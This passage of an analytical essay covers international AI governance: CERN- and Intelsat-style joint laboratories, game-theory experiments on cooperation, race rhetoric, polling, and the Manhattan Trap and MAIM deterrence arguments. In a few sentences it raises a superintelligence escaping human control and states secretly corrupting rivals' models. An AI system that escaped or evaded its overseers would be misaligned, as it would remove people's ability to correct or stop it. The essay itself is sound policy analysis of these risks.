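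By a "CERN for AI", European politicians usually mean a laboratory that would help Europe catch up. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* reports that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said she wanted to replicate CERN's success. It adds that Switzerland, where CERN is based, might be left out because it is not in the EU. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* estimates that a European version would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens call for one real centre modelled on CERN, with long-term public funding, and warn against using the name for something weaker.

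### A single laboratory for the most advanced work

The boldest proposals would give one international laboratory the exclusive right to train the most powerful models. One of them, the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), would add a separate agency to monitor everyone else. Only countries that accepted the agency's checks could import large numbers of advanced chips, and the laboratory would share its finished models under the agency's supervision. This plan closely resembles the 1946 plan for an Atomic Development Authority, but it would control chips instead of uranium.

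Some people in the industry like the general idea. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, wants companies and countries to pool their efforts in one secure and transparent civilian project. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) discuss a joint laboratory as a response to the risks of highly advanced systems. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every other big company agreed to one. He said "I think so", and that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI came near (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). His answer describes an assurance game, but nobody has yet arranged for the other companies to pause.

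### A project led by the United States

Belfield calls a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable", because AI matters too much for security and the risk of theft is too high. He proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the large Western companies. Among Western options, he ranks an allied project first for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, second for security, behind a purely national project, and last for feasibility. The ranking is his own judgement, and he says that specialists do not agree. His preferred model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies paid different shares of the cost and received technology and aircraft accordingly. He admits that the programme ran notoriously late and over budget.

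Intelsat may be a better precedent, and Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines it in detail. The United States and its allies founded it in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. The technology was commercially valuable and strategically important. The United States could have built the system alone, but it chose partners because it wanted to win over developing countries in its contest with the Soviet Union and needed them to accept ground stations on their territory.

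The United States began with about 60% of the votes but needed some allied support for major decisions. Its share was due to fall later, and a new agreement capped it at 40% from 1973. So the United States gave its allies some control over a technology in which it led, to compete with Moscow. The Soviet Union set up a much smaller rival system in 1971.

In January 2026, Forethought drafted an AGI treaty based on Intelsat. The treaty's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside their joint project, hire one or more companies to do the work, and put half of the data centres in the United States. The American government would hold 52% of the votes and so decide most questions. Choices such as what goals to give the AI or when to release it would need two-thirds of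 the votes and the consent of six founders.

### Objections and replies

Security gets harder with every government that has access. Belfield replies that a joint project would still be better protected than companies are now. The draft treaty would also encrypt each model and divide it among the founders, if that proves technically possible, so that a spy in one country could steal only a useless part. All founders could shut down the data centres. These measures are meant to guard against thieves and equally against the United States, which might otherwise seize the project once AGI existed.

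ITER shows that a joint project can be slow, but Intelsat had its first satellite in orbit a year after its founding and covered every continent within five years. Intelsat bought from whichever company offered the best price and quality, and one American firm managed the system, whereas ITER's members divided up the manufacturing between them. Intelsat also had a head start, because the American firm had ordered the first satellite before the agreement. An AI project run like Intelsat need not be slow. But the training runs under the draft treaty would be perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, which would bring AGI closer. The treaty's author accepts this in exchange for being able to stop and start.

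A single laboratory would also hold enormous power. Because of the votes and shutdown switches, the United States would face more restraint than it would in a national project, and Forethought thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely than one country to become a dictatorship. The draft offers the other 180 or so countries a share of the profits, cheap access to the models and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. Their citizens would have to trust those nine governments to keep that promise, because they would have no other protection.

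I think the most serious objection is that the project excludes China, because this concerns the project's purpose. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, with full enmity and μ set at 1, merging four Western teams into one would leave two racers instead of five and lower the chance of disaster from 80% to 50%. Only a merger that included the Chinese team would remove the reason to cut corners. Defenders reply that a large lead would let the project slow down at dangerous moments. That works if the lead is large and China does not respond by racing harder or threatening the data centres.

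Forethought's proposal gives China incentives to join. Taiwan would not be a founder, China could buy a share, and any country that stopped training frontier models would receive the benefits, while the rest would lose AI-related trade. The Montreal Protocol used a similar mixture of rewards and penalties. But under that agreement China had to give up a refrigerant, and it had the same vote as other developing countries. Under Forethought's treaty, China would have to accept a permanent American majority in decisions about what may be the most important technology of the century. Soviet leaders rejected a less demanding proposal, the Baruch Plan, in 1946.

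*A CERN for AI is a distraction* makes a different objection, that the versions governments might build would do little for safety and the useful versions are unrealistic. It argues for binding limits on dangerous AI first, then an inspection agency. Some merger plans need both anyway, because a laboratory can't have exclusive rights unless someone can stop other laboratories from doing the same work.

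### What exists in 2026

No government has set up a laboratory with exclusive rights, and the joint projects under way are European. On 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) presents it as a step for "sovereign" European research. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reported that at the same Paris gathering President Emmanuel Macron said of competition with the United States and China that "we want to win this race". The initiative's membership policy is roughly the same as CERN's, but its competitive motive is closer to Apollo's.

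The initiative's non-profit laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. It plans to study models of the physical world, simulation and new training methods. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports resources of more than €1 billion, including €800 million that private partners have pledged over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. AMD, an American chip company, is a founding partner. The founders favour open science but have not decided who may reuse the results.

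Other European schemes are more scattered. In June the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages (The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*). It has also invited bids for up to seven very large computing centres, backed by up to €10 billion of public money, with decisions due by early 2027 (ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*). RAISE, a programme to give scientists access to AI, relies on pledges from companies and foundations (The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*). CERN itself is working with the French company Mistral on a model to interpret particle collisions (CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*).

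None of these matches the scale assumed in the plans for a single laboratory. The seven countries behind the Paris initiative are considering contributing 100 million hours of chip time a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running continuously. Belfield estimated in 2024 that one leading training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips.

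## Do people cooperate more when a goal or danger is presented as shared?

People who want governments to cooperate on AI often hope that leaders might stop treating it as a contest if it were described as a danger to everyone, or as a way to cure diseases everywhere. Psychologists and economists have tested similar ideas since the 1950s on schoolboys, students and air force pilots. Some experiments changed what the participants could gain or lose, and others changed only the wording.

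### The Robbers Cave camp

In the summer of 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys, aged about 11, to a camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. The researchers posed as camp staff. They split the boys into two groups, which named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles, and kept them apart for about a week. Then they held a tournament with prizes only for the winners. The groups soon burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins.

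Shared meals and film shows did not reduce the hostility, because the boys used them to trade insults and throw food. Sherif then gave the groups problems that needed everyone's effort. The staff blocked the camp's water supply, and both groups searched for the fault. When a truck that was supposed to fetch food would not start, boys from both groups pulled it with their tug-of-war rope. Eagles made up about 6% of the friends Rattlers named at the end of the tournament and 36% after the joint tasks. The share of Rattlers among the friends Eagles named rose from about 8% to 23%.

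Sherif called these tasks superordinate goals, which both groups want and neither can reach alone. Many of the shared goals people suggest for AI don't meet that definition. In Townhall in November 2026, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute urged American AI companies to turn from self-improving systems to curing disease, and asked President Trump to aim the Genesis Mission at cancer. Every country would like a cure for cancer, but Thayer also writes that American companies control more of the necessary computing power than any institution in history, so on his account they would not need China's help.

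Sherif had tried a similar experiment at Middle Grove, New York, in 1953 but abandoned it. The boys made friends before the staff divided them into groups. When the staff secretly damaged their belongings to start a quarrel, the boys suspected the staff and stayed friends. The psychologist Gina Perry, who searched Sherif's archives and interviewed former campers for *The Lost Boys* (2018), argues that he had decided on his conclusion in advance and that the staff stirred up the conflict in 1954 too.

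Perry's criticism weakens the lesson about shared goals less than it weakens the study's best-known lesson, that groups of ordinary boys turn on each other as soon as they compete. But Sherif had only one pair of groups and no comparison camp where staff simply waited for tempers to cool, so nobody can tell how much of the reconciliation the tasks caused.

### One game with two names

Whereas Sherif changed what the boys could achieve alone, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, changed only what a game was called. They had 48 Stanford students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money, telling half that it was the Wall Street Game and half that it was the Community Game. About a third of the Wall Street players cooperated in the first round, compared with about two-thirds of the Community players. They found much the same with Israeli pilots, who played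 in Hebrew.

Dormitory advisers at Stanford and flight instructors in Israel who knew the players predicted who would cooperate, but their predictions were useless. Even when the researchers drew attention to the change of name, the forecasters expected it to change cooperation by only 15 to 20 percentage points. Cooperation probably depends less on character, and more on what people think the situation calls for, than we assume.

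Later experiments gave weaker results. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold and colleagues, 2023) lists eleven experiments with such labels. In the largest two-player experiment, with 448 participants, the Community name raised cooperation by 18.5 points, about half the original effect. Several others found no clear difference, and a few tended in the opposite direction. Names also seem to matter less in larger groups. Bernold and colleagues tested 188 people in Zurich, in groups of four. People contributed more under the Community name than under the Wall Street name over ten rounds, but not when they made a single decision. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players contributed more under the Wall Street name.

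*Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) mentions a 1974 study in which players, none of them diplomats, cooperated more in a game about "international negotiations" than in one about "economic bargaining".

When the effect appears, the best explanation is that players use the game's name to predict what others will do. In the 448-person experiment, the effect disappeared when one player moved first and the other could see that choice before responding. If the word "community" made people kinder, it should have worked there too. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* also supports this explanation, although there the Wall Street name had the advantage. That advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for what players believed about one another.

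### A loss that everyone wants to avoid

AI risk is more like a game in which the whole group suffers if it does too little. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave students in groups of six €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120, everyone kept their remaining money. If the group fell short, its members had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on which group they were in.

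A player who pays a fair share of €20 has €20 left if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Players therefore clearly gained from reaching the target only at the 90% risk. Even then, five of the ten groups missed it. One group in ten reached it at 50%, and none did at 10%.

Groups did better in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the 90% version. Every group reached the target, even when players started with anything from €20 to €60, but poorer players gave up a larger share of their money than richer ones, sometimes twice as large. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups also did better when players could tell each other how they felt about the group's prospects. This was true even in culturally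 mixed groups, though determined free riders took no notice.

These players knew how much they had to pay to be safe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, asked what happens when people don't know. They divided 400 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip earned each group member €0.05. Each member lost €15 unless their group bought at least 150 chips. Before buying, the students announced non-binding pledges.

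In some groups, the size of the loss was uncertain and could be anything from €10 to €20. In others, the threshold was uncertain and could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips.

| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided the loss | Average total pledged | Average total bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 147 | 151 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 144 | 156 |
| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 158 | 77 |
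| Both | 0 of 10 | 155 | 80 |

Groups cooperated just as well when they didn't know how bad the disaster would be, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know the threshold that would trigger it. Groups with an uncertain threshold pledged slightly more than the others but contributed about half as much.

The players' incentives explain why. Suppose a player knows that the threshold is 150 chips and that the others have bought 135. Buying ten chips instead of the 15 needed would save the player €5 but bring on a loss of €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The chip costs €1 but is worth only 20 cents to the buyer, 15 cents from the lower risk and 5 cents from what the chip earns. It is worth €2 to the whole group, so the game has become a prisoner's dilemma again.

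With these payoffs, complete safety would be worth paying for only if the range of uncertainty were less than about 16 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg later tested this kind of dividing line, below which theory predicts that cooperation will succeed, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). Barrett told Climate Central that climate science could never reduce the uncertainty enough. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a vague threshold is still better than none, because people contribute more when they know that a disaster lies somewhere ahead.

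Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be before people lost control of it. Advocates of restraint put much of their effort into showing how terrible this would be. These experiments suggest that they would do more good by finding out where the danger begins, since a government that thinks the threshold may be far off can always justify building a slightly more capable system. The experiments also suggest that when the threshold is uncertain, governments can make generous promises that they don't keep.

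The comparison with superintelligence has limits. The students pooled their contributions, so one student could give more to make up for another who gave less, whereas the least careful developer of superintelligence might decide the outcome. The students also had no prize to win by crossing the threshold first.

### From players to governments

Governments form expectations about each other, as players do, so the finding about names probably applies to them to some extent. But *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut et al., 2003), a review of 130 comparisons from laboratory games, found that groups competed considerably more than individuals facing the same choices. Members of a group can encourage each other to be selfish on the group's behalf, and they expect the other group to do the same.

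Leaders also answer to people who want them to bargain hard. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) divided 18 players into six "countries" of three. When countries chose representatives to play for them, they tended to elect selfish ones. These representatives held back their contributions until fairer ones made up most of the difference. The groups still got close to their targets, at the expense of the fair players. Countries racing to superintelligence could not make up for each other in this way.

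A government can also use a common cause to gain time. The Soviet Union prepared a large series of nuclear tests while a pause in testing was still in force, then began the series in 1961. A country that is behind in AI might welcome a joint pause as a chance to catch up, and a country that is ahead might propose cooperation on terms that preserve its lead. Both would talk about humanity's common interest, as a sincere government would.

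Sherif's boys could not fool each other in this way, because they could all see who was pulling on the rope. The camp staff also controlled both groups and could arrange a problem that took both to solve, a power no one has over the United States and China.

Laboratory games also differ from diplomacy in that a neutral experimenter names the game and both players hear the same name. Governments choose their own labels and can use one abroad and another at home, as American officials did with smallpox eradication. A rival has good reason to discount a label that a government can use without giving anything up.

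### The language of an AI race

Fewer people have studied whether hostile labels do harm. The best-known early warning about such labels for AI came from Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They thought that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it would spread fear and discourage the discussion between countries that safety requires. A real race would be a separate danger, they thought, because developers would cut corners and states might come into conflict. They suggested describing AI as a shared priority for the good of the world rather than as a race. The paper appeared the year after China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and more than four years before ChatGPT.

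Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), when American politicians and executives routinely spoke of a race. He argued that the idea of a US-Chinese race for decisive advantage had little basis in what China was doing. Transformer supports this with China's AI+ Initiative, the country's fullest statement of its AI strategy, which focuses on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Chinese term for AGI also sounds less dramatic, since it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". But China's latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, mentions exploring ways to develop AGI.

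*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines how technology companies and investors promoted the idea of a race. Transformer's article, by one of the co-authors, describes several cases. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win "the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million defence deal in 2022. In its 2025 suggestions to the government for an AI policy, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in support of every proposal.

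The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* similarly concludes that talk of an arms race is a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them government support. The companies still talk this way. Rendall and colleagues quote an August 2026 essay in which Mark Zuckerberg favoured "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

This is good evidence that companies profit from the language of a race, but weaker evidence that the language changed policy. American officials had their own reasons to worry about China, and might have restricted chip exports even if nobody had called the competition a race. Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cited it in favour of export controls on chips, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, said that America would win by exporting them. Since the idea of a race can be used to support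 either policy, it seems to leave governments a good deal of choice. Transformer also discloses that its main funder has close links to Anthropic and paid for some of the policy organisations that the article discusses.

Critics of describing AI development as a race mostly argue that the description is self-fulfilling. Verity Harding makes this argument in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a Cambridge essay collection. According to Computer Weekly, the contributors think that whether leaders act on the description matters more than whether it is accurate. The laboratory results make this plausible, because a hostile label could lead each side to expect the other to behave worse. There is little direct evidence from China. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant told the American researcher Samm Sacks that the first line of Trump's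 AI Action Plan, which announces a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules.

### What the public wants

American voters have been less keen than their leaders on an AI race. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, asked about a thousand Americans to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and "moving forward on AI as fast as possible to be the first country" to have extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred the careful approach, *Time* reported. But the question described that approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people could choose it without wanting to cooperate with China.

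Gallup found something similar in 2025 in a survey sponsored by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which the former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded. The group has no reason to favour delay, since it exists to keep the United States ahead of its rivals in technology. In *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Most also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

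Opposition is stronger when the question is about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building it, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. In that survey, 64% thought superhuman AI should either wait until it was proven safe and controllable or never be built, and 5% wanted it developed as fast as possible. Thayer cites a September 2026 poll in which a majority, including a majority of Trump voters, favoured an immediate halt to developing superintelligence, and another in which 63% thought it could destroy humanity. He doesn't name the pollsters or give the wording of the questions, so these figures deserve less weight.

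Many people want both safety and a lead in AI. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. On average, respondents weakly agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so support for one policy barely predicted support for the other. A president could probably find majority support for either policy by choosing which question to ask.

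The polls by the AI Policy Institute, Gallup and the Future of Life Institute did not test whether Americans would accept a halt if China carried on. This matters because, in an assurance game, restraint makes sense for one side only if it expects the other to hold back too.

Few Chinese polls have covered whether to race ahead with AI or slow down. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole. In 2023, the Center for Long-term AI in Beijing ran a small online survey about Western researchers' call for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Only about a quarter of respondents supported the pause, although about 90% wanted an ethics and safety framework for large AI models. Both surveys predate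 the AI incidents of 2026, so Chinese people may be more worried now.

### When the words change and the payoffs stay the same

Describing AI as a common danger can help two governments that are already in an assurance game. In one of the earlier examples, a government should hold back if it sees at least a 47% chance that its rival will too. Suppose the new description raised each government's estimate of that chance from one-third to two-thirds, matching the difference between the Wall Street and Community players. Both governments would then stop racing and hold back, even though their payoffs had not changed.

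The same increase in trust would achieve nothing if the governments thought defeat was much worse, so that each needed to be 92% sure the other would cooperate. It would also achieve nothing in a prisoner's dilemma between governments that care only about their own payoffs. Many students cooperate in that game anyway, presumably because they dislike taking advantage of someone who trusted them, but a government would be unwise to rely on its rival to have the same scruples when its security is at risk.

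Over the seven rounds that Liberman and colleagues ran, cooperation declined under both names as players responded to what their partners had done. It stayed higher in the Community Game, so those players kept part of the advantage the name had given them. Two governments that began by calling AI a common danger might have a similar advantage, but each would soon judge the other by the AI systems it trained.

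## Would it serve humanity better if one side won?

Many Americans who want to win at AI think a victory by democracies would be better for people everywhere, including in China. If they are right, competing hard serves the common interest, and there is no reason to override the rivalry.

### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for one side winning in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman quote his prediction that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He feared that a dictatorship with this power could make its rule permanent, so he wanted the United States to build superintelligence first.

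He also thought winning would be safer. If two projects are nearly level, either one could fall behind by stopping to fix a problem. A country that is two years ahead can stop for six months and still be ahead. Rendall and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner as saying that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The United States could use some of its lead for extra safety work, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

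Dario Amodei proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that supported it, which he compared to Atoms for Peace. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) describes a plan in which autocracies would receive benefits for not attacking democracies, and AI would help their people get past censorship until they won reforms for themselves. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union broke up.

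Amodei has since become more worried about AI itself. In a January 2026 essay, covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he said that democracies should use AI for defence but never for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. By September he wanted to slow down, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that companies could take this time without giving up the American lead. He also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and guard against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

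The lead he wants to protect is mainly in computing power, which Anthropic calls the most important ingredient of leading models. Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security policy, said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that hardware would be America's advantage "for the next several years". He assumes that the Chinese military can use whatever Chinese technology companies develop. Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors were short of chips, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

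### What Washington has adopted

American policy has followed part of this argument. Transformer reports that the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because officials believed the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

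The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that the United States must win the AI race as it won the space race. The plan calls for fewer rules, more data centres and more exports of American AI to allies. It also supports research into understanding and controlling AI systems. The Genesis Mission order of November 2025 tells the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers with government scientific data, so that researchers can train AI models to speed up discovery.

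Both documents aim for a broad lead in science and the economy, and neither sets up the crash programme for AGI that the commission wanted. Katzke and Futerman say a country can pursue such a lead without racing to superintelligence. The arguments against that race therefore don't show that the United States should stop trying to lead in AI generally.

### The fear of a world authority

Some people distrust worldwide control of AI more than rivalry. Immanuel Kant warned in 1795 that a single world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism". The economist Bryan Caplan updated the argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Dictatorships have often weakened because their subjects and officials could see that people in freer countries lived better. Under a totalitarian world government, they would have no freer country to look to, so the regime might last much longer.

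AI makes this worry more pressing. Inspectors would need extensive surveillance powers to find every hidden data centre, and a single international laboratory might control the only superintelligence. An agreement could also strengthen bad governments by giving them technology and a share of the profits.

These are good reasons to limit the powers of any international body. They count most against a single laboratory with exclusive rights, and much less against a treaty in which independent states give up one dangerous activity and check on each other. They also count against outright victory by one side, because a country with "complete dominance" over all others would be a world authority that most people had never chosen.

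### How Beijing sees an American lead

Chinese officials say nobody should dominate AI. After Amodei's September essay, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A senior security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

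American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a stronger one. China's Commerce Ministry replied that many AI companies do this, and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". In a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newspaper said the aim was to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from decisions about governing AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that the essay was contradictory because Amodei wants China's help in slowing AI worldwide but also wants to slow China in particular. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported his remarks in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism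 as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), which also quotes Amodei's hope to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

Chinese leaders have reason to be suspicious. The United States has far more AI computing power than China and restricts what China can buy. The Soviet Communist Party lost power in 1991, so "eternal 1991" sounds to the Chinese Communist Party like a plan to overthrow it. Xi Jinping has instead called for a framework for governing AI that includes developing countries, and Chinese companies release capable models that anyone can run. A country that can't afford American AI, or doesn't trust it, may see more benefit in those models than in an American lead.

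The Chinese position is also convenient for a country that is behind. China would benefit from an end to chip controls, and sharing models helps its companies win users from American ones. Its leaders also plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and they might object less to a Chinese monopoly.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating if the assumptions that make it look necessary are true. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first.

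A decisive advantage would require a sudden jump in capability, since rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene. It would also require a way to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. But a government that saw a rival close to such an advantage would have a strong reason to stop it, with cyberattacks or even a limited military strike.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and reject them all. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to. The project might stay secret, but its data centres and electricity use would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back from attacking because it thought it could still win, but then the race would be too close for the leader to slow down for safety. Spying creates a similar problem, because China would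 erase the lead if it stole the American models and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

The same beliefs imply that losing control of AI would be more dangerous. A system that could defeat the Chinese military could also defeat the American one if it escaped. A sudden jump in capability would leave little time to test ways of controlling it. Even if a superintelligence were obedient, whoever ran it would have the same advantage over other Americans as the United States had over other countries. A few people in a company or a security agency might then be able to carry out a coup and end the democracy that the race was meant to defend.

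Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, their name for an assurance game. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This supports their view that verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

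But these payoffs make being left behind only slightly worse than a mutual race, even though Katzke and Futerman assume that nothing is worse for a state than being at an enemy's mercy. If being left behind is worth −50 instead of 0, the required chance rises from 11% to about 86%.

In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it regards these outcomes as equally bad, it will build. It would hold back if an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%, or if the added risks of war and of tyranny at home made building the more dangerous choice. Katzke and Futerman think those added risks are serious but don't estimate them.

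They also dismiss the case of an unaware rival too quickly. A government might start racing early as insurance because it expects its rival to understand superintelligence later, which is what Aschenbrenner expected of China.

### Losing the race or starting a war

Rendall and colleagues point out a simpler danger, which is that the United States could lose the race, perhaps to a competitor that joined because of American talk about winning.

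They also think a race could cause a war that nobody planned. If military AI speeds up fighting, leaders will have less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might let AI decide when to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. Secret cyberattacks might also disable some of each side's weapons without its knowledge, so both could go to war expecting to win. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the two countries.

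The third danger they identify is loss of control. A race takes time and money from safety research and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it. Even careful developers will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious of them may decide for everyone what risks to take.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a lead would solve these problems the way Aschenbrenner hoped. His plan requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then to accept American terms or be defeated in a war with acceptable losses. It also requires an American government that wants to use its lead to improve safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be properly controlled.

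### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the major powers may soon be able to prevent each other from winning. If one government saw that a rival was close to building an AI system that would make the rival dominant, it could sabotage the project. Each power would know this and might therefore hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear threat that deterred both superpowers in the Cold War. It presents MAIM as a description of a likely situation, not a recommendation to attack.

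*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible attacks of increasing severity. A government might start by hacking a rival or secretly corrupting its model, and in extreme cases destroy data centres or the factories that supply their chips. Deterrence through the threat of such attacks, known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would not depend on trust between rivals. It could also discourage a reckless project that its own government had failed to stop.

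For MAIM to be stable, each side must be able to see what the other is building and to damage it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that better security could make secret sabotage impossible, leaving governments with only the threat of missile strikes, which would be much more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear power over work that still looked harmless, so a rival might not believe the threat.

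Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger, because nobody can mistake a nuclear attack for ordinary activity. A training run that leads to superintelligence might look much like one that doesn't. If so, the threshold would be uncertain, as it was in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, and each side could tell itself that one more step was safe.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives past examples of states sabotaging each other's weapons programmes. The Allies attacked Nazi Germany's nuclear work, the United States and Israel hacked Iran's, and the United States hacked North Korea's. But these attacks are weak evidence that the threat of sabotage deters states, because it had not stopped any of the three programmes from starting. Iran repaired the damage and carried on, and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025. North Korea went on to build more weapons. Neither country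 could have retaliated on the scale that China could.

Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for decisive advantage in AI. Such a bid looks unwise because it fails if the threats work, and if a rival can no longer rely on secret sabotage, it may attack openly. An ordinary lead in AI is less likely to provoke sabotage or attack.

### How likely is loss of control?

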